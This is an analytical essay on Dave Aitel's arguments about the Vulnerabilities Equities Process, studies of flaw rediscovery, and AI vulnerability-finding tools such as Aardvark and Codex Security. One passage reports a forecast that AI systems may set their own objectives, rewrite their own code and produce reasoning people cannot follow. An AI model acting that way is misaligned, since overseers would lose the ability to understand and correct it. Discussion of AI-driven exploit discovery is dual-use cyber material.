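Aitel and Tait estimated that an agency needs about two years to put a new flaw into full use. It has to write an exploit that gets past modern defences and works every time, then integrate it with its other tools. This was part of their case against letting agencies use a flaw briefly and then disclose it, which they called "a mindbogglingly terrible idea". An agency on a short deadline might have to give up a flaw before it was ready to use it. If it had used the flaw, disclosure would expose its past operations. Schwartz and Knake had asked Congress for money so that agencies could find replacements, but Aitel and Tait replied that few people can build such exploits and that money does not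 quickly increase their number.

Aitel and Tait also objected that disclosure subsidizes rich companies, because taxpayers fund the search for a flaw and the company then patches it whenever it chooses. Microsoft sent reports to a team in India. Aitel and Tait thought Indian or Chinese spies could penetrate that team fairly easily, so a rival government might learn of a disclosed flaw before customers received the patch. They also pointed out that most breaches do not involve zero-days.

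They and Healey drew almost opposite lessons from the leak. In their view, an agency whose tools have just appeared on the internet needs a new set, so it should keep many flaws in reserve. But a thief can steal the reserve too. The Shadow Brokers published more tools in April 2017, including the exploit that WannaCry's makers used the next month. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but the worm still spread widely among unpatched machines.

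Aitel and Tait accepted that the government should sometimes disclose flaws, such as one in software that Americans use heavily and adversaries rarely do, or one that an enemy is already exploiting. They opposed judging flaws individually, arguing that understanding hundreds a year would take "an expert staff of thousands". They wanted officials to set goals instead. For example, the police might get priority for unlocking iPhones, and the Defense Department for anything commonly used in Iran. The government might also make sure Microsoft fixed the bugs a Chinese team was finding in Word, while pretending an American team had found them.

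With goals, officials could settle many easy cases and argue about priorities they understand, but the technical work would remain. To fix the bugs the Chinese team was finding, someone would have to identify them, and a flaw useful for unlocking a suspect's iPhone is also present in senators' phones.

### The exchange with Mailyn Fidler

Mailyn Fidler, a policy researcher who studied governments' use of zero-days, replied in Just Security with *The Vulnerability Equity Process Should Consider More than Intelligence Community Needs*. She accepted that disclosure could expose sources and that companies did not always patch, but she objected that Aitel and Tait judged the VEP mainly by its effect on intelligence agencies. American law has long limited what those agencies may do with information about Americans, even when the limits are inconvenient, and a secret flaw in common software leaves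 Americans exposed too.

She thought the case for scrutiny was even stronger when the police used zero-days, because their targets are often Americans. She suggested separate, stricter rules for police use, and perhaps a reviewer from outside the executive branch. She wrote that disclosing flaws only when it suited national strategy would "essentially neuter" the process. She was also sceptical of bundling flaws. Healey had estimated that the NSA held only a few dozen, which might not be enough for a bundle, and reviewers might look less carefully at each flaw.

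Fidler also needed an example of outsiders finding a flaw that a government had kept secret, and she chose badly. She cited MS08-067, a Windows flaw used in Stuxnet. In *The Tech Does Not Support the VEP* (2016), Aitel pointed out that this flaw first appeared in version 1.001 of Stuxnet, which its authors compiled in 2009. Microsoft had patched the flaw in 2008, and the Conficker worm had already made it notorious. Nobody could rediscover a secret that was no longer secret. Aitel allowed that someone might have used the flaw before it went into Stuxnet. He guessed that Fidler was thinking of another Stuxnet flaw, in the Windows print spooler, which he said a Russian newspaper had published without anyone noticing. (It was a Polish hacking magazine.)

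Fidler corrected the article and substituted MS10-046, a flaw in how Windows displays shortcut icons. She wrote that researchers had revealed independent attacks using it in June 2010, before a patch existed. This was not quite right either, because the researchers had found Stuxnet itself that June. Zlob, a piece of criminal malware, was a better example. Symantec had found that it used the same flaw in November 2008, so at least two groups had the flaw before Microsoft knew about it.

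Aitel presented the mistake as proof that one cannot "just study policy at Harvard and understand this issue". It did show that Fidler had not known the history of the bug, but her argument for oversight does not depend on Stuxnet. Whether anyone outside the FBI should review how it breaks into an American's phone is a question about civil liberties, regardless of when a piece of malware was written. In Just Security's *A Response to "The Tech"*, Fidler added that if the VEP was only public relations, the government should strengthen it.

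Aitel also denied that he and Tait had proposed disclosing flaws in bulk. They had written that bundling was "a concept that might be adopted in better future processes", which Fidler could fairly criticise. But their point about staffing still weakens her argument, because reviewers from outside the intelligence agencies would also need technical experts, and many of the best work for the agencies under review.

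### How often two parties find the same flaw

Both sides were guessing about rediscovery, the chance that a second party will independently find a flaw. That chance depends on how many flaws there are to find. Suppose two teams each hold 100 flaws drawn at random from the same pool. If the pool contains 1,000 flaws, each flaw the first team holds has a 1 in 10 chance of also being held by the second, so they share 10 on average. If the pool contains 100,000, they share 0.1 on average, and there is about a 10 per cent chance that they share any.

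If the first team disclosed everything it held, it would destroy a tenth of its rival's stock in the small pool and almost none in the large one. Aitel and Tait's doubts about single disclosures and about overlap therefore make more sense if the pool is large. Aitel returned to the question of the pool's size in 2025.

Real teams go after the same popular products, often with the same tools, and read the same conference talks. They also tend to find the easy flaws first, so they share more flaws than they would if they searched at random. If two teams each find 100 flaws, and half of each team's flaws come from the same 500 easy ones, they will share about five of those (50 × 50 / 500), however large the rest of the pool is. Teams with different targets share fewer, since a team studying Iranian industrial controllers will not find many iPhone flaws.

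In March 2017 RAND, a research organisation, published the first of two attempts to measure how often outsiders rediscover stockpiled flaws. For *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) obtained records of more than 200 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private group they called BUSBY. They checked whether anyone else had since found and disclosed the underlying flaws, and more than half were still publicly unknown. A rediscovery rate means little without a stated period, because outsiders disclosed 0.87 per cent of the stockpiled flaws in a typical 90 days, 5.76 per cent in a typical year and 40 per cent over the whole 14 years.

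Ablon and Bogart estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average, though a quarter do not last much beyond 18 months. If Aitel and Tait are right that an agency needs two years to get a flaw into full use, more than a quarter of the flaws would become public before then. RAND's median of 22 days for writing a working exploit is consistent with the two-year estimate because it excludes the time spent finding the flaw and building the exploit into operations.

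The long lifetimes supported the case for keeping flaws secret. But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that RAND counted flaws that became public, while critics of secrecy worry most about rivals who find a flaw and don't disclose it.

In July, Harvard's Belfer Center published the original version of *Taking Stock* (2017), in which Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris gave a much higher estimate of rediscovery, 15 to 20 per cent a year. They counted flaws that more than one person had reported to the makers of Chrome, Android, Firefox and OpenSSL. Combining this rate with an estimate of the NSA's holdings, they suggested that flaws the government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year.

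Aitel thought the 20 per cent figure looked wrong and checked it against the public data. In *Something is very wrong with the Belfer bug rediscovery paper* (2017), he described reviewing the 468 Chrome records that the paper counted as duplicates. Most came from Google's own fuzzers, programs that feed junk input to software until it crashes. The same fuzzer had hit the same bug repeatedly, and each hit had produced a new report. He found about 45 genuine rediscoveries, a rate he calculated as 1.3 per cent.

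Six days later, Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, admitted that they had misread the Chrome labels. They also withdrew the claim about the NSA, which they now described as "at best, a thought experiment". For the October revision, Herr, Schneier and Morris checked the Chrome duplicates by hand and counted only serious flaws that two different parties had reported. Herr and colleagues arrived at these figures:

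| Software | Period | Flaws | Found more than once | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Aitel took an afternoon to find a serious error that peer reviewers had missed. But his replacement figure was too low, because he counted only the duplicates that had an official vulnerability number and divided them by all 3,397 records, including those without one. The corrected Chrome rate is about eight times his.

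Aitel still disbelieved the results after the correction, and blamed "fuzzers, fuzzers, and more fuzzers". Herr and colleagues did count a flaw as rediscovered if Google's fuzzer and an outsider had both found it, reasoning that attackers run fuzzers too. That is a fair way to estimate how often an ordinary attacker will find what a defender has found, but it is less useful for flaws that a specialist found by reading code for months. Herr and colleagues conceded that they could not say how their rates applied to an intelligence agency's stock of flaws. Their method also misses some rediscoveries, such as that of Heartbleed, which two parties found within days of each other but OpenSSL's records credit to only one.

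Aitel preferred RAND's number because it matched "every vulnerability researcher's 'gut feeling'". But RAND's records were secret, so he could not have examined them as he had the Chrome data. The two results are also compatible, since RAND studied working exploits in a private collection and Herr's team studied bugs that people chose to report. Neither study measured the overlap between American and rival stockpiles, which was the subject of Aitel and Tait's claim.

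### The 2017 charter and Aitel's later proposals

On 15 November 2017, six months after WannaCry, the White House published the rules as *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. The government would disclose flaws unless it had "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using them. The document named the agencies on the review board, including the Departments of State and Commerce, and required regular review of any flaw the government kept secret. Schwartz and Knake got only part of what they had asked for, because the NSA remained the secretariat and agreements with sellers or foreign partners could still prevent disclosure.

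Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator and a former head of the NSA's hacking unit, promised annual figures in the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing to Do* and called disclosing every flaw "tantamount to unilateral disarmament". Like Aitel and Tait, he thought American disclosures were unlikely to close the holes adversaries were using. Charlet, Romanosky and Thompson (2017), in *It's Time for the International Community to Get Serious About Vulnerability Equities*, welcomed the charter and urged other countries to set up their own processes. They noted that some observers also wanted to know how governments acquire flaws and protect their tools from theft, but expected governments to reveal little about either.

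Three weeks later, in *The proxy problem to VEP*, Aitel argued that the process should set broad guidelines and never rule on a particular flaw. He used DirtyCow, a flaw in the Linux kernel, to show how much work a ruling takes. Reviewers would need to know whether it affects Android, how far back it goes, whether it works on a machine with very little memory or under heavy load, and whether it will still be there in a year. He thought each question would take an experienced team at least a day, and asked where the government would find these engineers when it needed them to write exploits.

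Going by his own numbers, the staff needed would probably be smaller than the thousands he and Tait had predicted. Ten such questions would take ten team-days per flaw, so 300 flaws a year would take 3,000 team-days, or about 12 teams working 250 days each. Aitel called the list of questions endless, so the figure could be several times higher, but a review board can decide many cases without answering every question. Even 12 teams would be a serious burden for an agency that struggles to hire such people.

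By October 2020, Aitel was proposing ways to repair the VEP. In *A 2020 Look at the Vulnerability Equities Process*, he still called judging flaws one by one its "original sin", because modern exploits usually chain several flaws and the value of each depends on the others. Disclosing one flaw can also lead researchers to others nearby. If the government reports a flaw in the graphics code of a hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual computers on one machine, researchers will search that code and may find flaws that an agency was relying on. He also wanted officials to consider how many exploits an adversary has. If China has an almost unlimited supply for Microsoft Word, fixing one flaw will hardly slow it down.

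Aitel argued that some missions move too fast for a committee. He wanted teams fighting foreign hackers to have blanket approval to use flaws, with the review afterwards. That would help the teams, but it would weaken the VEP where agencies use flaws most, because an adversary may have captured the exploit before the review.

Aitel also wanted the government to presume that it would not disclose any flaw it had bought, and to bring the sellers into the discussion. The sellers know a lot about the flaws and the surrounding code, but they lose money when a vendor patches a flaw, so they are poor judges of whether it should be patched. His last proposal was to measure how the VEP affects operations and public security, even if only by collecting anecdotes. This proposal is the hardest to object to, and it would have helped both sides in 2016.

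Congress had already passed a law in December 2019 ordering the intelligence agencies to report to its intelligence committees on their use of the VEP, including a few unclassified totals. The first public total, released in early 2025, showed that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023. Ten of those had been through the process in earlier years, so reviewers do sometimes change their minds. The government did not say how many flaws the agencies had kept.

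The 2017 charter is still the public version of the rules. Amy Gaudion has argued on the Army War College's War Room podcast that it is time to change the process. The Trump administration has set up Gold Eagle, which The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes as a Treasury-based effort to help companies and agencies find and patch flaws. The government still uses the VEP to decide which flaws it may keep.

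## AI and cyber power, 2023 to 2026

### When AI became a main subject

Before 2023, Aitel mostly mentioned AI in passing. In December 2017 he complained that a policy paper focused too much on AI and scale. In October 2022, on the Cyberlaw Podcast, he discussed American plans to cut China off from AI technology. That episode also covered the FBI's weaknesses, Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter and security labels for household devices, according to Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of dave aitel*.

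AI was a main subject of Aitel's writing by 21 June 2024. His CyberSecPolitics post *Automated LLM Bugfinders* (2024) responded to Project Naptime, an experiment by Google's Project Zero. Researchers at Meta had asked LLMs to find flaws in small practice programs, and the models had done poorly. Google's team gave the models tools such as a debugger, and the best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, solved just over half of Meta's examples when given 20 attempts. Aitel had spent "the past few months" building a similar system, so his work on LLMs dates back at least to that spring. He said that everyone he knew was working on LLMs.

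Most of the post is about engineering. Aitel thought too many designers let the model plan the whole job, an idea he called "nonsense". His system, CATALYST-AI, gave each AI agent a narrow question and left ordinary Python code to decide which agent ran next. He added, "It's always possible that as the LLMs get smarter, I get wronger." He mentioned policy only briefly, pointing out that Congress was already considering export controls on "the exact things everyone I know is working on". He had made the same complaint about the Wassenaar rules.

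Aitel began writing about AI and cyber power before he worked for a company that sold LLMs. SC World's biography describes him as a partner at Cordyceps Systems, where he led a machine learning and data science team. When he was a guest on *The Three Buddy Problem Podcast* on 5 July 2024, the host introduced him as the company's chief executive. He joined OpenAI later that year, and has since had a stake in the subject, much as he had a stake in export controls when he ran Immunity.

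His machine-learning work also predates the LLM posts. He spent a couple of years on SocialCyber, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and had slides from it from 2022. Sergey Bratus, who ran the programme, held that nobody can secure software without understanding both the code and the people who write it. This idea looked prescient in the spring of 2024, when it emerged that a contributor calling himself Jia Tan had won the trust of the maintainers of XZ, a widely used compression tool, and slipped a backdoor into it.

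In April, Aitel searched 5,000 leading Python packages for contributors who resembled Jia Tan. He looked for a Gmail address made of a name and a number, and a time zone that covers mostly China. He reported on CyberSecPolitics that 310 packages, about 6 per cent, had at least one such contributor. He presented this as alarming, but he built the pattern from a single case, and it fits many innocent programmers in China and Singapore. His figures on neglected software are more worrying and don't require guessing anyone's nationality. Of the 5,000 packages, 525 were at risk because of packages that nobody had updated since 2020.

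That November, he recommended a conference talk about VulnHunter, a tool that had found real flaws in Python applications from their source code alone. The speakers, Marcello Salvati and Dan McInerney, had learned to give the model narrow tasks and only the relevant code. Fine-tuning it on examples of flaws had backfired because it then flagged flaws everywhere. In *Hacking the Edges of Knowledge*, Aitel (2024) added that, in his experience, careful wording of the instructions mattered less as models improved. He also wrote that finding a vulnerability requires working out what the code's author intended and assumed. His next Lawfare essay was mainly about whether a machine can do that.

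### "AI and Secure Code Generation"

Aitel and Geer published the essay in June 2025. They begin with Google, where LLMs were writing a quarter of new code by the end of 2024. They call this "vibe coding", but programmers generally use that term for accepting a model's code with little or no review, and Google's engineers still reviewed the code. Aitel and Geer do raise a real problem with judging the security of such software. People do this by counting bugs, reading code and working out what the programmer meant, and it was unclear how well these methods would work on code with no human author. Nobody knew whether LLMs wrote more bugs than people, fewer or different ones.

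Aitel and Geer consider the largest unknown to be whether bugs are sparse or dense. They write that fixing one of six flaws in a program is "a 15 percent improvement" (the correct figure is nearly 17), while fixing one of 6,000 makes no difference and the search for it wastes time and money. Aitel's 2016 argument against disclosing flaws one at a time assumed that bugs are dense, but he and Geer treat this as an open question. They add that AI tools might make the question moot by eliminating whole classes of flaw.

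AI could also make the density of flaws moot by working fast. In both of their examples, somebody fixes one flaw. If a tool instead led to 500 fixes a month while programmers introduced 100 new flaws, the 6,000 would be gone in 15 months. Density is a reason for despair only while flaws are hard to find. The owners of the software would still have to install the fixes, which is often the slowest part.

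Aitel and Geer also distinguish a hazard from a risk. A buffer overflow, a flaw that lets input overwrite memory it should not reach, is a hazard. It becomes a risk only if an attacker can reliably use it to take over a machine. A web server may contain a serious-looking flaw that no outsider can reach because the network's configuration or another layer of protection blocks access. Many security tools don't account for this and label code "vulnerable" because it resembles code that attackers have exploited before.

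Aitel and Geer call such a tool a "pointing machine" and compare it to a child who has learned to point at a dog and name it but cannot tell whether it bites. They want a "knowing machine", which would understand how code behaves in its surroundings and which hazards matter there. Spectre, a vulnerability that researchers revealed in 2018, shows why pointing is not enough, because no single line of code was at fault. Hardware and software that were each correct combined to leak secrets when a processor guessed what a program would do next. Aitel and Geer therefore suggest testing whether an LLM understands a program by asking it for inputs that defeat the program.

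The essay is inconsistent about how close LLMs were to judging whether an attacker can really exploit a flaw. It first says this takes "distinctly human expertise" and is "firmly beyond current AI capabilities". It later says LLMs can imagine realistic attacks and in many cases foresee problems better, faster and more cheaply than "humans alone". These claims conflict because foreseeing a realistic attack involves much of the work of judging exploitability.

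Their warning about patches is clearer. An N-day used to get little attention once the vendor had fixed it, often with only a line or two in the release notes. An LLM can read every change to a program and work out which ones repair a security flaw, so "every vulnerability patch is effectively a public disclosure". Attackers compared old and new versions of software long before LLMs, but the work took skill and time, so they examined only some patches. If it becomes quick and easy, even obscure fixes to obscure products are worth examining, and customers who patch slowly are in more danger.

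Their example of a patch that attracts this kind of attention is the one for a subtle bug that OpenAI had found in OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines. The bug turned out not to be exploitable. The essay doesn't disclose that Aitel worked for OpenAI until the biography at the end, after the example. The connection doesn't weaken the argument, though a flaw found by another company would have worked just as well.

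The most speculative passage is about threat models, which are engineers' descriptions of what a system must protect and from whom. Aitel and Geer expect AI systems eventually to set their own objectives, rewrite their own code and decide for themselves which threats matter. People would then ask why the AI considered something a bug at all and get no answer they could follow, a situation Aitel and Geer call "losing the plot".

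Existing guidelines for secure software assume that the programmers are humans who can be held accountable. Aitel and Geer want the government to replace periodic audits with continuous monitoring by AI, and to apply stricter rules to AI-generated code in systems where a failure would do the most damage. They also want records of the models, prompts and datasets behind the code, modeled on the "software bill of materials", which lists a program's components. If someone discovered that a particular model habitually made a particular mistake, owners could use these records to find the code it had written, though the records would not show that the code is safe.

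AI companies also sell continuous monitoring by AI. In *OpenAI Security Research*, a March 2025 message to the DailyDave list, Aitel (2025) said that at an event about using AI for security, he hoped to demonstrate software he was working on. OpenAI launched a product that monitors code continuously four months after the essay appeared.

### The forecasts against 2026

The product was Aardvark, and OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* lists Aitel among its contributors. Aardvark reads a whole codebase, writes a threat model for it and then checks each new change. When it finds a suspected vulnerability, it tries to trigger the flaw in an isolated environment to confirm that someone could exploit it. Aitel and Geer had firmly placed much of this work beyond AI in their essay. OpenAI said at the launch that Aardvark had been in service for "several months", so it was probably running, or close to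 it, when the essay appeared. Aitel may have been unable to discuss an unannounced product, or he may have thought a test in isolation fell short of the judgement he and Geer had in mind. An isolated copy of a program does not reproduce the customer's network, and whether a hazard is a risk often depends on that network.

Aardvark found 92 per cent of the known or planted flaws in a set of test projects. The figure is weaker evidence of how well it finds flaws that nobody knows about, and it leaves out false alarms. OpenAI renamed the tool in March 2026, and its *Codex Security now in research preview* reports that false positives fell by more than half during the trial, but gives no starting rate, so it is hard to tell how many remained. The new version could also test a suspected flaw in a running system set up to match the customer's own, which partly answers the objection about isolated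 copies.

In *OpenAI Codex Security*, Aitel (2026) challenged readers of the DailyDave list to plant a flaw that a person could spot and an attacker could realistically exploit, and to see whether the tool missed it. This is a better test than the 92 per cent figure, because the people choosing the flaws would be trying to make the tool fail.

By March 2026 the essay's view of exploitability already looked too cautious. Aitel and Geer had expected human experts to supply the evidence that a suspected flaw can be triggered. According to OpenAI, testing in a running system could let Codex Security provide that evidence by building a working proof of concept. But this is the company's description of its own product, and the tool validated findings only where it could, leaving people to judge the rest.

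Aitel and Geer were also too cautious about memory. An LLM can consider only a limited amount of text at once. They put the limit at a few long novels and counted it among the obstacles to LLMs matching "even an average human's skill" at finding bugs in code. They knew that models could get round the limit by working in small steps and writing summaries for themselves, but considered these methods immature. Aardvark's threat model is a summary of this kind. In October 2025, in *Offensive AI Con*, Aitel (2025) described a talk by Ruikai Peng, who was apparently 16, and Olivier Laflamme. They had used LLMs to analyse the compiled software inside consumer devices, without the source code, and showed that their method had found a zero-day.

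Firefox provides some evidence that bugs are dense rather than sparse, at least in large, old programs. People had been searching the browser for flaws for two decades when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed in version 148. Mozilla then announced 271 fixes in version 150 for bugs found by a stronger Anthropic model, Mythos, so the first model had evidently left many bugs unfound.

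The number of fixes can't be compared directly with the number of entries in Mozilla's official advisory, because Mozilla often puts many memory bugs under one entry. The newsletter Resilient Cyber drew attention to an analysis that found only 41 numbered entries in the advisory for version 150, three of which credited Claude, and treated this as a discrepancy of more than 90 to one. Neither count shows how many of the bugs an attacker could have used. The same kind of problem was central to Aitel's 2017 work on the Chrome data.

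Patch counts have risen across the industry. OpenAI said that over 40,000 vulnerabilities were publicly catalogued for 2024. Resilient Cyber reports that FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, projects 66,000 for 2026, and that Mozilla fixed nearly 500 security bugs in a single month. AI does not account for all of the increase, since more software and more people reporting flaws would also raise the total.

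In 30 days, Codex Security scanned more than 1.2 million code changes and reported 792 critical findings and 10,561 high-severity ones, or roughly one critical finding per 1,500 changes and one high-severity finding per 114. These figures exclude any vulnerabilities the tool missed, so they cannot establish how dense vulnerabilities are in the code. Running a second, independent tool over the same code and counting the overlap would help.

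Aitel and Geer foresaw that as AI took over the search for bugs, people would have the harder job of "deciding which bugs actually matter". Volunteers who maintain free software later told OpenAI that they had plenty of vulnerability reports, but that too many of them were poor. OpenAI responded by having its AI rank and test its own findings, which gave the AI part of the job that Aitel and Geer had expected people to do.

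The warning about patches has also held up. The newsletter *Resilient Cyber* predicts that AI will cut the time between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation from weeks to hours. It also reports a joint warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that advanced models could reshape cyber capabilities "within months rather than years". In a July 2026 working draft, *AI Security Policy*, the internet-security engineer Eric Rescorla (ekr, 2026) called AI models "very effective" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. He judged that the situation favoured attackers and might continue to for some time. Attackers need only one flaw that works, while defenders have to install every fix on every machine.

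In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026), Jason Healey, Aitel's opponent in the 2017 argument over strategy, expects widespread vulnerabilities to again matter more than stealthy intrusions. When the SQL Slammer worm struck in January 2003, Healey was working at an investment bank, which took its security team's advice and disconnected from the internet for a week while it patched. His forecast resembles Aitel's complaint after WannaCry that policy writers had missed the return of the worm.

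So far, the fear of unreadable threat models has not come true in products. Codex Security writes its threat model in plain language and lets the customer edit it, and people review the patches. But Aitel and Geer were worried about systems that choose their own objectives, while Codex Security works for a customer who can correct it. Even when the threat model is readable, a reader may not be able to follow how the AI arrived at each finding.

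### Measuring cyber power

These results bear on an older question about how to compare the strength of states that hack. In June 2016 Paul Rosenzweig, a former homeland-security official, came back from a conference at Columbia University with a list of problems scholars had not solved. The first problem listed in Rosenzweig (2016), *What Are The Important Cyber Conflict Questions (and Answers)?*, was how to define cyber power when there is no equivalent of counting tanks or aeroplanes.

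Aitel replied on CyberSecPolitics (2016) the same month. He considered measuring how well a service breaks in, how good its implants are, how it extracts and analyses data, how it combines hacking with other work such as running spies, and what it achieves. He chose implants because they are probably the easiest to examine. Success at breaking in is partly statistical, and the value of a stock of exploits depends on how quickly it depreciates. Results often reflect how aggressive a government lets its hackers be, which is different from how good they are.

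Aitel's scale runs up to 5 and grades each service separately, because a national score would hide the difference between the NSA, a 5, and the FBI, a 3. A simple version grades an implant's sourcing, networking and persistence. The scale is roughly exponential, so each step costs far more than the one before and may improve results only slightly. Aitel thought outsiders could grade services using public reports and material collected by incident-response firms. One heavily attacked company told him that the Russian service targeting it scored 4 or 5 in every category.

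Investigators can only grade implants they have caught, so the method will underrate a service whose best implants nobody has found. It will also underrate one that relies on stolen passwords and leaves no implant. Still, it gives an analyst something specific to examine, which most talk of "sophisticated" attackers does not.

Aitel later lost faith in this kind of exercise. In 2024 he wrote that sorting adversaries into tiers feels useful but is not, because the techniques of an impressive operation are commonplace a month later. He argued that a frightening adversary has huge resources, motivation and innovation, and that AI would not suddenly turn a minor adversary into a major one. He also called it a dead end to regulate technology for its ability to find zero-days, because simple fuzzers were still the best way to find them. His point about fuzzers has aged badly, since Aardvark finds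 flaws by reading code and running tests rather than relying on fuzzers. Regulation is still difficult, though, because defenders need the same ability to find the flaws they must fix.

On 15 September 2025, Uren and The Grugq (2025) discussed the limits of a state's cyber power in *Between Two Nerds*, a podcast about intelligence and hacking, and linked to Aitel's 2016 post and Rosenzweig's list. Tom Uren covers policy and intelligence, and The Grugq is a pseudonymous security researcher. In July 2026 they returned to the subject to ask how much cyber power depends on people, and whether AI was changing that.

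Aitel's older answer depended heavily on people, since in 2016 he and Tait treated skilled exploit writers as the scarce resource. AI can now do some of their work. A state would still have to choose its targets, get past defenders who fight back and make use of what it stole, so resources and motivation still matter. But if a small service can get from a model some of the skill that used to take years to train, it is hard to share Aitel's confidence that AI will not promote minor adversaries.
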